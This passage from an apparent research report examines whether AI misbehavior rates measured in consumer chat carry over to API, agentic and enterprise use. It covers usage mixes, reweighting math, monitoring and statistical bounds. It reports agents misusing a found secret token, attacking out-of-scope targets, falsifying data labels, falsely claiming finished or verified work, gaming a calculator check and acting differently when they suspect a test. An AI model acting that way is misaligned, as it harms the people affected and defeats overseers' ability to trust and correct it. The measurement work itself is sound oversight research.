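Other differences could make the employee rate lower than the customer rate. People who build these models probably write clearer instructions than most customers and know better which tasks not to give an agent. Apart from deliberate tests, they have little reason to trick it into causing harm. The broad access and high settings seem more likely to raise the employee rate than lower it, but without data on customers, it is unclear which group's rate is higher overall.

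With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring all tool-using work outside the company for misbehavior, using a system similar to its internal one. It may now be able to compare customer and employee misbehavior rates directly by grading random samples of turns from both groups on the same severity scale.

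## How the measured traffic mixes compare

Coding's share of AI use ranges from less than 5% to more than half, depending on the study. The range is partly due to differences between companies' customers, partly to whether people use chat, an API or an agent, and partly to how each study counts use. Applying a misbehavior rate from one kind of traffic to another requires separating these three causes.

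Most published chat data come from individual accounts, but *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant Microsoft offers alongside Word, Outlook and its other office software. The study classified 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, each drawn at random from a different conversation, and estimated that 82–89% of use was for work. It shows how people at companies use chat on its own.

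### The studies side by side

In the table's last two columns, figures with the same letter use the same kind of label, and figures without a letter have no counterpart in their column. The Claude.ai and API rows use November 2025 data from Anthropic's January index (2026) because Anthropic changed its labels soon afterward. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), the February data use a newer version of the government's occupation codes.

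| Provider and study | Traffic included | Traffic excluded | Unit of count | Period | Coding share | Measure of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 ChatGPT study | Free, Plus and Pro plans | API, organizations' plans | Message, one per conversation | May 2024 – June 2025 | 7.6% (A) | 40% "doing" (C) |
| OpenAI, Signals | Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans | API, Codex, organizations' plans | Message | September 2026 | 4.6% (A) | Share of "doing" messages (C) |
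| Microsoft, Counts and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Help inside documents, restricted EU data, schools | Prompt, one per conversation | February 2026 | 14% (A, roughly) | None |
| Anthropic, January index | Claude.ai Free, Pro and Max | Team and Enterprise plans | Conversation | November 2025 | 34% (B) | 45% automation (D) |
| Anthropic, January index | First-party API | Cloud resellers | Prompt and response | November 2025 | 46% (B) | About 75% automation (D) |
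| Anthropic, June index | Chat and Cowork | Claude Code and API, reported separately | Conversation | April–May 2026 | About 17% of outputs | Autonomy from 1 to 5 |
| Anthropic, study of agents | Tool calls on the API | Requests without tool calls | Tool call | Late 2025 – early 2026 | Nearly 50% | At least 27% with no visible human involvement |
| OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues | Codex, compared with ChatGPT | API | User, turn or token | To June 2026 | 60–67% of outside users are developers | 60.3% of turns use an external tool |
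| OpenAI, Enterprise Signals | Business customers' ChatGPT and Codex | Individual accounts | Message or token | June 2026 (tokens) | Nearly 75% of agentic messages, including system and agent operations | 64% of output tokens come from Codex |
| OpenRouter | Requests through its router | Direct purchases from developers | Token | November 2025 | Over 50% | Share of tokens in requests that end in a tool call |

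The Claude.ai and API coding shares are the safest pair to compare, since Anthropic applied the same task labels to both in the same week. The ChatGPT and Copilot shares are less comparable. Counts and colleagues assigned their own categories to OpenAI's topics by hand and put requests to analyze Excel data under Technical Help. They took one prompt per conversation, so their 14% is closer in method to the 2025 ChatGPT study than to Signals, which gives long conversations more weight.

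Studies that both use O\*NET can still label conversations differently. Anthropic matches each conversation to one of thousands of narrow tasks. Counts and colleagues used O\*NET's 332 broader work activities and let one conversation count toward several. They also labeled what the user wanted separately from what Copilot did. Conversations averaged 1.68 activities in users' goals and 3.26 in Copilot's actions. For example, a manager checking a travel policy might be assessing regulations while Copilot is explaining them. The same conversations therefore produce different mixes for requests and for the assistant's work.

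Coding also makes up about half of Anthropic's API records, half of its API tool calls and half of OpenRouter's tokens. These figures don't independently confirm one another, because all three units give long jobs extra weight.

### Coding differs widely between companies' chat products

In November 2025, coding's share of use differed by 12 percentage points between Claude.ai and Anthropic's API. Technical requests had made up around 5% of ChatGPT use that summer, nearly 30 points below coding's share on Claude.ai. Coding use therefore differed more between the two companies' chat assistants than between Anthropic's chat and its API.

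Personal use explains only a little of the difference between companies. Technical Help made up 10% of ChatGPT's work messages in the 2025 study and 14% of Copilot prompts. The gap between ChatGPT's work messages and all Claude.ai conversations, including personal ones, is still 24 points.

The labels probably explain more. When labeled by task, coding made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* also reports. When labeled by output, it made up only about a sixth of the June sample, which included Cowork. If a stricter label had halved both November figures, to 17% for Claude.ai and 23% for the API, the gap between them would be 6 points. Claude.ai would still be about 12 points above ChatGPT, so the difference between companies would be smaller than it first appears but still twice the gap between Claude.ai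 and the API.

A company's other products also affect what people do in its chat window. Programming assistance made up 20% of prompts from Copilot users in software development and IT, less than coding's share among all Claude.ai users. Some of this group's technical questions were probably labeled "information inquiry", which made up another 37%. Microsoft also sells GitHub Copilot, a separate assistant for programmers, so many of these users may do their coding there.

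Technical requests are rare on individual ChatGPT accounts, while most outside users of Codex, OpenAI's separate product for programmers, are developers. The small gap in coding between Claude.ai and Anthropic's API may therefore reflect how many programmers use Claude.ai, rather than a general similarity between chat and other products.

### Delegation differs widely within each company

Automation was about 30 points more common on Anthropic's API than on Claude.ai in November 2025. The API's larger share of coding can't account for this. Let $a_1$ be the automation rate for coding and $a_0$ the rate for everything else, and suppose that both rates are the same on the two services. The extra coding would then raise automation on the API by

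$$(0.46-0.34)(a_1-a_0)\le 0.12.$$

Even if all coding were automated and nothing else were, the difference in automation would be 12 points. Other differences in the task mix could add to that, but Anthropic had also found more automation on the API within nearly every task in its August data. The unit counted probably accounts for some of the rest.

Tool use differs similarly at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that external tool calls were almost three times as common in Codex turns as in ChatGPT turns.

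No comparable measure exists of how much delegation differs between the two companies. OpenAI labels single messages and Anthropic labels whole conversations, so the similar figures of 40% for ChatGPT and 45% for Claude.ai don't show that their users delegate about equally. The 40% is the share of ChatGPT messages labeled "doing". Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT* describes these as requests for the chatbot to complete a task, which sounds much like automation. The gap between chat and API is large, but nobody can yet say whether it is larger than the gap between the companies.

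API traffic and coding agents also differ from chat in opposite directions on autonomy. API users left Claude fewer decisions than Claude.ai users did, while Claude Code users left it more than chat and Cowork users did. A study that combined the API and coding agents into one "non-chat" category could hide much of this difference.

### Choosing a unit for the question

The ranking of chat and agents can depend on whether usage is counted in users or tokens. Among people with organizational accounts in June 2026, ChatGPT had more users than Codex. Only 17.3% of active users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 63.3% of the output tokens.

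In the other two groups that Johnston and colleagues studied, the ranking was the same on both measures. ChatGPT was ahead on individual accounts, and Codex was ahead among OpenAI's staff.

A reversal happens when a minority uses the agent heavily enough. Let $u$ be the share of active users who use Codex, and $k$ the average Codex output of those users divided by the average ChatGPT output of all active users. Codex's share of tokens is then

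$$\frac{uk}{1+uk},$$

which is more than half when $uk>1$. For organizations, $k$ was about 10, so Codex needed only a tenth of users to produce most of the output. For individuals, $k$ was at least 20. At that intensity, Codex would overtake ChatGPT in tokens once about 5% of individual users had adopted it. The real threshold may be higher, because later adopters will probably use it less than the enthusiasts who came first.

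Users are the natural unit for measuring how many people AI affects. Counting accounts estimates the number of users reasonably well for consumer chat but badly for the API, where one retailer's account may serve thousands of shoppers. A faulty answer would affect those shoppers, and the provider may have no reliable way to count them.

Tokens are a better measure of how much the model produces, but a rough measure of useful work. In work conversations on chat and Cowork, Anthropic found that building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. One app therefore counts as much as 15 or more explanations. Token use doesn't always match the market value of the work either. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a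 twentieth as many tokens. Counting completed tasks would measure useful work better if researchers could tell where each task began and ended.

The best unit for counting a model's chances to misbehave depends on the behavior. A false claim to have finished a job appears in the reply to the user, so researchers can count turns. An unauthorized deletion happens in a tool call, so tool calls are the better unit. For harm that builds up over several steps, researchers need to count whole trajectories.

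### Whether consumer chat is becoming less representative

How far a chat-only sample misses the overall coding share depends on two quantities. If chat makes up a fraction $a$ of all use, and coding makes up a share $s_H$ of chat and $s_O$ of everything else, the sample is too low by

$$(1-a)(s_O-s_H).$$

The error grows as use moves out of chat and as the two mixes diverge. Both changes seem to have happened, but the evidence for each comes from a different company.

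In Anthropic's data, the traffic mixes of Claude.ai and the API are diverging. The gap between their coding shares was 8 percentage points in August 2025, 12 in November and about 15 in February 2026. This fits Anthropic's view that coding is moving to the API. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the trend, since PPC Land reports a February sample of one million conversations. The new occupation codes and the growth of Claude Code could each explain some of it.

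Coding's share of use has also fallen in other chat products. On individual ChatGPT accounts, technical requests fell from 13.5% of messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. Counts and colleagues found that programming's share of requests in Copilot Chat fell between June and September 2025. They suggest that programmers may have moved to GitHub Copilot and similar tools but say that this needs confirmation. New users with other interests lower coding's share of all AI use as well as of chat, so these declines alone don't prove that chat has become less representative.

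The best evidence that use is moving out of chat comes from OpenAI's business customers. Their output came overwhelmingly from ChatGPT in the period Chatterji and colleagues studied, which ended in March 2026. By June, most of it came from Codex, according to OpenAI. A sample of chat alone would therefore have missed far more of these customers' AI output in June than in March, even if the tasks in each product had stayed the same.

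Consumer samples have therefore become a poorer guide to the work AI does, especially technical work and work at organizations. They are still a good guide to what most individual users do, since fewer than 1% of them had used Codex by June. But some of the mismatch with enterprise use already existed. About a third of the information-seeking requests in Copilot Chat were for company-specific information, which probably appears much less often in consumer chat.

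The difference between chat and agents also appears to be shrinking. Johnston and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and that some Codex exchanges are ordinary conversation. OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT Work, which can use a computer's tools, edit files and carry out multi-step tasks. In *From asking to doing*, OpenAI links this rollout to people increasingly using ChatGPT to produce things. If agentic work moves into the chat products, samples from those products could become more representative again.

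That will depend on what the samples include. OpenAI's page for Signals excludes Codex but doesn't mention ChatGPT Work. In Enterprise Signals, OpenAI counts only Codex tokens as agentic use, although it also describes ChatGPT Work as agentic. Labeling single user messages would also miss most of what an agent does. If someone asks ChatGPT to prepare a sales presentation, the label would be the same whether the model suggests an outline or spends an hour searching company files and building the slides.

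Adding tools to chat doesn't necessarily lead to more delegation either. Between August and November 2025, Claude.ai gained file creation, lasting memory and reusable skills, while the measured share of automation fell by four percentage points. Anthropic suggests the new features may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, although a change of labeling model could also explain the fall. Chat shows little sign so far of catching up with agents in coding. Technical requests are still a small share of individual ChatGPT messages, well after ChatGPT gained its own tools.

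## Applying a chat misbehavior rate to API, agentic and enterprise work

A misbehavior rate measured in consumer chat may be wrong for API, agentic or enterprise traffic, because people use them for different tasks and because the model may behave differently even on the same kind of task. Researchers can correct for the difference in tasks if they know the mix of tasks in chat and in the other traffic. To correct for the difference in behavior, they need misbehavior data from the other traffic, and very little of that is public.

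### Reweighting by task type

An overall misbehavior rate is a weighted average. If $w_t$ is the share of turns that belong to task type $t$, and $r_t$ is the misbehavior rate within that type, the overall rate is

$$R=\sum_t w_t\,r_t.$$

With $H$ for chat and $O$ for other traffic, the difference between two overall rates is

$$R_O-R_H=\sum_t (w_{tO}-w_{tH})\,r_{tH}+\sum_t w_{tO}\,(r_{tO}-r_{tH}).$$

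The first sum is the effect of the different mix of tasks. Reweighting corrects for it, because this requires only the chat rates and the task shares of both kinds of traffic. The second sum is the effect of different behavior on the same type of task, which reweighting does not correct for.

Johnston and colleagues report that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns use an external tool. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 turns without tools and 100 of every 100,000 turns with them.

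| Cases per 100,000 turns | ChatGPT mix | Codex mix |
|---|---|---|
| From turns without tools | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| From turns with tools | 21.9 | 60.3 |
| Total | 37.5 | 68.2 |

Reweighting raises the rate from about 38 to about 68, a factor of 1.8. With these shares, the factor could be at most 2.75 (60.3% divided by 21.9%) whatever the rates were, and it would reach that limit if the model misbehaved only when it used tools.

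The second sum has no such limit. If the rate among tool-using turns were 500 per 100,000 in Codex instead of 100, the Codex total would be about 309 per 100,000. The different mix would account for 31 of the 272 extra cases, and the different behavior for the other 241.

OpenAI's published figures suggest that the second sum could be large in practice. In simulated Codex work by its own staff, OpenAI found minor misbehavior (severity 1 or 2) in 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, all from conversations with at least one tool call. In ChatGPT, at most about 1.4% of GPT-5.4's turns had any misbehavior label. Even if every one of those labels belonged to the 21.9% of turns that use tools, the rate among tool-using turns would be only about 6.4%, so the share of tool use alone doesn't explain the gap. The graders' different instructions probably explain some of the rest,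 and the models differ too.

A finer division of tasks would help. The category "uses a tool" covers both a web search and a command that deletes a database, and splitting the two would move some of the difference from the second sum to the first. But fine categories quickly run short of chat data. If one chat turn in 1,000 edits a file, a sample of 200,000 turns contains about 200 such turns, too few to measure a misbehavior rate of 0.1%.

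Some tasks may not appear in the chat sample at all. If they make up a share $m$ of the other traffic and have an unknown misbehavior rate $u$, the overall rate is

$$R_O=(1-m)\,R_0+m\,u,$$

where $R_0$ is the rate for the remaining tasks. With $R_0$ at 68 per 100,000 and $m$ at 10%, the total is 61 if the model never misbehaves on the missing tasks, and 161 if it misbehaves on 1% of them. So a tenth of the work could more than double the estimate, and chat data contain no information about $u$.

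### From turns to sessions

People who use agents may care more about how often a whole session goes wrong than about the rate per turn. If each turn in a 100-turn session had an independent 0.068% chance of misbehavior, the share of sessions with at least one instance would be

$$1-(1-0.00068)^{100}\approx 6.6\%.$$

Turns in one session are unlikely to be independent, because they share a user, a codebase and a set of instructions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found a link between separate sessions. They studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from public repositories and counted an episode of misalignment when a developer's objection showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after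 a session without one. Some of this difference may arise because some projects are harder or some developers more demanding, but that would also mean the sessions aren't independent.

The 6.6% would be considerably lower if cases clustered within sessions. At the same rate per turn, 1,000 sessions of 100 turns contain 68 cases. Independent cases would fall in about 66 of those sessions, but cases in groups of five, each group within a single session, would fall in about 14, or 1.4%.

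A turn in Codex also often contains far more work than a turn in chat, where a tool-using turn may involve only one web search. Suppose each tool call has a 0.1% chance of an unauthorized action. A turn with one call then has a 0.1% chance of containing such an action, and a turn with 60 calls has a 5.8% chance, even though the risk per call is the same. The chance of a false claim in the final message wouldn't rise in the same way, since each turn has only one final message.

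### Why rates differ within a task type

#### Longer and broader tasks

Giving an agent a larger task creates more opportunities for it to misbehave, but the data don't show every kind of misbehavior increasing. Tang and colleagues compared agents built into code editors with agents that developers run from the command line, where tasks tend to be broader. They found 0.132 episodes of misbehavior per user turn in editors and 0.051 on the command line. However, among episodes that harmed a system, those on the command line more often affected something outside the project, such as an online service (7.8%, compared with 1.6% in editors).

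Multiplying the published shares gives roughly 31 cases of outside damage per 100,000 turns on the command line and 19 in editors. The most far-reaching damage was therefore somewhat more common on the command line, even though episodes in general were much less common there. These estimates are based on only about 34 and 15 cases, and the two groups used different agents for different work. Still, they show how a setting with a lower overall rate could have a higher rate of the outcome that matters most.

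#### Tool failures

Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, and business software can fail in ways that a chat user's web search doesn't. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of commercial APIs that agents use as tools, describes a "silent drop", in which a service ignores a filter and returns a larger set of plausible results. An agent that asks for one customer's unpaid invoices might receive every customer's invoices and send reminders to all of them. According to the study, the measured frequency of such failures depends largely on which services researchers sample. A misbehavior rate from one company's agents may therefore depend as much on that company's software as on the model.

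Agents also have more requests refused than chat assistants do. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a test of 19 models, false claims were the most common violation. Typically, the system refused a change the agent had requested, and the agent told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. Counting all violations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon broke the rules in 24% of the runs it answered and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 37%. These rates come from test tasks, so they don't estimate how often customers encounter violations.

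#### Instructions from the developer

Companies that build on the API write their own instructions for the model, and small differences in wording can have large effects. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases without a policy in its instructions on when to ask for confirmation, and in 8.0% with one. For unauthorized transactions, the rate fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's overall rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so researchers can't apply the effect measured on one model to another.

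The UK AI Security Institute found a larger effect in simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Clarifying the instructions therefore reduced the rate by a factor of 30. Two customers using the same model for the same kind of task could have very different misbehavior rates, and a chat rate wouldn't predict either one.

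#### Less human review

A person who reads each answer can stop an error before the model builds on it. Only 9.3% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent corrected itself after the developer objected, and in 3.0% it did so unprompted. Unprompted correction may be more common than this, because agents can fix mistakes before anyone complains. But if a company runs the same agent overnight, nobody will object until morning, and by then later steps may depend on the mistake.

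Review also affects measurement. A study that counts user objections would find a misbehavior rate of zero in a fully automated process, no matter how badly the agent behaved.

#### Different models and settings

The same model name may refer to different systems in different products. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, it kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. It also ran the safety tests for the August versions at their lowest reasoning settings, which cover the vast majority of use, but OpenAI's staff often run Codex at the highest settings. A comparison of "GPT-5.6 Sol in chat" with "GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex" could therefore involve two versions of the model with very different amounts of reasoning.

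### Which chat rates carry over

A chat rate can be too high or too low for other uses, depending on the behavior. The table sorts some of the behaviors that OpenAI measures by how useful a chat rate is for estimating the rate in coding and automated office work. The sorting is a judgment based on the differences described above, since nobody has measured all of these behaviors in both settings with the same grader.

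| Behavior | Chat rate as an estimate for other work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | Probably too high | People rarely confide in a coding agent or an invoice system |
| Claiming real-world experiences | Probably too high | The behavior mostly suits personal conversation |
| Fabricating facts or hiding uncertainty | Possibly a reasonable start | The same kinds of question occur in both settings |
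| Claiming to have finished a task | Probably too low for agents | Long jobs have more parts that can remain undone |
| Lying about tools | Probably too low for agents | Agents use tools in more turns |
| Deleting data or misusing credentials | No estimate | Ordinary chat rarely offers the access, and the chat study has no category for it |

Emotional reliance shows why "API traffic" is too broad a category to apply a chat rate to. The chat rate would overstate the problem for a company that uses the API to sort invoices, but it could be far too low for a company that runs a companion app, because nearly all of the app's users have come for a relationship with a character. The companion app isn't a minor exception, since roleplay makes up a large part of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter.

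The chat rate for fabricated facts seems the most likely to carry over to other uses. If someone asks for the date of a court ruling, a model may be about as likely to invent one in ChatGPT as in an enterprise assistant or a program that calls the API. Agents also fabricate facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol, while editing a research draft, wrote that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that this was false.

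The evidence that false claims of completion occur in both settings is stronger than the evidence that they are equally common. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.4 misrepresented its work as complete in about 0.26% of turns. The corresponding category in Tang and colleagues' data, inaccurate self-reporting, works out at roughly 2.7% of turns in editors and 1.4% on the command line. But that category includes honest mistakes, such as an agent saying that a button works when it doesn't. OpenAI's grader could check the model's reasoning, while Tang and colleagues mainly relied on the developer's next message.

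GPT-5.4 lied about tools in chat at a rate of about 207 per 100,000 turns. If all of those cases occurred in turns that used tools, and nothing else changed, the reweighting limit for Codex's share of tool use would be roughly 570 per 100,000. The true Codex rate could be much higher if each Codex turn has more tool results to misreport.

Chat data are least useful for actions that change files, permissions or running systems. In one simulated task, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a service's settings and used it without permission to read Slack messages. A chat model with no access to the service might have given bad advice about the notifications, but it couldn't have taken the token. The rate of bad advice in chat therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would misuse credentials.

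Enterprise chat is the easiest case for reweighting, because employees type questions into much the same kind of product as consumers do and read the answers. The main differences are that employees ask about work more often, attach more documents and connect the assistant to company data. Reweighting can correct for the larger share of work questions if the provider publishes task shares. But the ChatGPT study excluded conversations with attachments, so it provides no rate for a question such as "What does clause 14 of this contract require?"

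### How well one set of chats predicts another

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best available test of whether a misbehavior rate transfers from one set of conversations to another. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on old conversations from GPT-5.2 and on GPT-5.4's own conversations, then compared both results with the real rate. This let them separate two sources of error. In their notation, where the arrow points to the model whose conversations they used,

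$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from running the model in a simulated environment. The two errors can offset each other. If using old conversations doubles the estimated rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be correct by luck.

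Using old conversations made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the worst one for GPT-5.4. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Since the old conversations can explain a factor of 2.5 at most, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors came mainly from a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed.

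That is encouraging for forecasts from one ChatGPT model to the next. The conversations came from the same product, after the same exclusions, only a few months apart. Moving from ChatGPT to Codex would change the requests, the tools and the length of the work, so the 2.5-fold figure is not an upper limit for that comparison. The calculator-hacking miss is arguably more relevant, because it shows how badly a forecast can fail when the surrounding software differs, even within chat.

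Williams and colleagues also estimated misbehavior rates from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, whose users had free access to the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had each of three newer models write the final response in these conversations. The estimated rates differed from the real ChatGPT rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give about 50%.

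Chats that were at least two years old and came from different users still gave a rough idea of which problems were common. This supports using one chat service's rate for another when nothing better exists and a two- or threefold error is acceptable. But the errors in some categories were larger than the averages suggest, and both sets of conversations came from chat.

Another difficulty for outside researchers is that they usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on WildChat for misaligned behaviors rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and they expect the effect to vary by category.

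OpenAI has since checked a newer version of its simulation on GPT-5.5's chat traffic. It found a median environment error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior. These medians are good, but they don't rule out another miss like the one on calculator hacking. Because the simulation had changed so much, OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had made before GPT-5.5's release.

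Agentic work is harder to simulate realistically. In the ChatGPT simulation, three measures of whether a model recognized or reasoned about a test were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra itself may account for some of that gap, since older models produced the original traffic and GPT-5.6 Sol showed such awareness in only 2.8% of the same simulated tasks. But if Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the simulation would understate its misbehavior.

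Williams and colleagues warn against extending their chat results to agents. They write that the success of the GPT-5.4 forecasts isn't evidence that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do, such as gaining new tools. They also say that public datasets like WildChat would need separate validation for agentic use.

### Published rates for enterprise and API traffic

No provider appears to have published a misbehavior rate for enterprise traffic or for outside companies' API traffic. The closest substitutes are based on a different population, on tests, or on a rough indicator of harm.

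Tang and colleagues' data cover outside users of coding agents, but only those who made their sessions public. The researchers acknowledge that private projects and internal company work are underrepresented. Their rate also depends heavily on how they define an episode. A language model first extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected almost half of them, often because the developer hadn't objected to the behavior. The remaining episodes came to 0.051 per turn on the command line. Most of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, and in an earlier version of that dataset, with about 6,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues had found objections in 41% of turns. This eightfold difference between studies of partly the same data would be much larger than most of the corrections that reweighting can make.

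Insurers have tried another approach. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares public incidents and lawsuits with the amount that companies spend on model APIs. Since 2023, lawsuits have grown about threefold and spending about 25-fold, so lawsuits per dollar have fallen to about 12% of their earlier level. This doesn't show that models misbehave less often, because most failures never lead to a lawsuit, suits take time to file, and many may concern matters unrelated to an agent's behavior, such as copyright. Spending is also a poor measure of how many chances models had to misbehave, since prices change and one long job can cost as much as thousands of short ones.

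### What a sample with no cases can rule out

When a provider finds no cases of a behavior in $n$ independent turns, the upper limit of about $3/n$ on its true rate $r$ follows from a short calculation. The chance of finding nothing is $(1-r)^n$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-r)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

In the Codex simulation, the grader gave Astra 34 flags at severity 3 or above in 54,218 tasks but none at severity 4, the level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. At 95% confidence, severity 4 behavior could still occur in up to about one in 18,000 tasks.

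A result of zero can be informative when the comparison rate is high. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. The upper limit on the rate with the explanation is 15 per 100,000, far below the 170 per 100,000 without it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

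Under the same rule, a large chat sample may reveal little about agents, because the relevant $n$ is the number of turns in which the behavior was possible. Suppose a provider grades 100,000 chat turns and finds no destructive actions. If the model had permission to change files in only 100 of those turns, the upper limit on the rate of destructive actions in turns with that permission is 3%, not 0.003%. If it never had permission, the sample gives no upper limit for such turns.

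The bound also assumes that the grader would notice a behavior from a single case. This is reasonable for a behavior that the grader has instructions for, but less so for an unknown one. Williams and colleagues' threshold for new kinds of misbehavior, 2.9 per 100,000, is nearly seven times the 0.43 per 100,000 that the simple rule gives for their 700,000 conversations. It is higher because their audit might need ten cases to notice a new behavior, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

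Clustering weakens the bound further. If 54,218 tasks came from a few hundred employees, and severe misbehavior depended mostly on how each employee set up the agent, the effective sample would be much smaller than the number of tasks.

### What providers would need to publish

For a sound estimate of misbehavior in API, agentic or enterprise traffic, a provider would have to release figures for that traffic itself:

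- The task shares in each product, with the same categories and the same unit of count, and each product's share of all turns.
- The number of turns graded and the number flagged for every task type and behavior, including zeros.
- The grader's rates of missed cases and false alarms in each product, checked separately on long trajectories.
- How the cases are spread across sessions and customers, and how much of the sample comes from the largest customers.
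- The model version, reasoning setting, tools and permissions, and whether a person reviewed the work.
- The traffic excluded from the sample, including customers whose contracts don't allow this kind of analysis.

The required samples are manageable for common behaviors. About 25 cases are enough to estimate a rate with a standard error of 20% of the rate, if the cases are independent and the grader is accurate. Finding 25 cases requires grading about 37,000 turns at a rate of 68 cases per 100,000 turns, and about 500,000 turns at a rate of 5 per 100,000. For rarer behaviors, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the situations in which misbehavior is likely, then correcting for this. For example, a provider could grade one in ten turns with permission to delete data and one in 10,000 of the rest, then weight each graded turn by the inverse of its chance of selection.

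The monitoring of customers' work that OpenAI introduced with Astra may already supply much of the necessary data for one model, but the company doesn't appear to have published a misbehavior rate from it. Counting alerts wouldn't be enough, because that would omit any misbehavior the monitor missed. OpenAI would also need to grade a random sample of the work that raised no alert.
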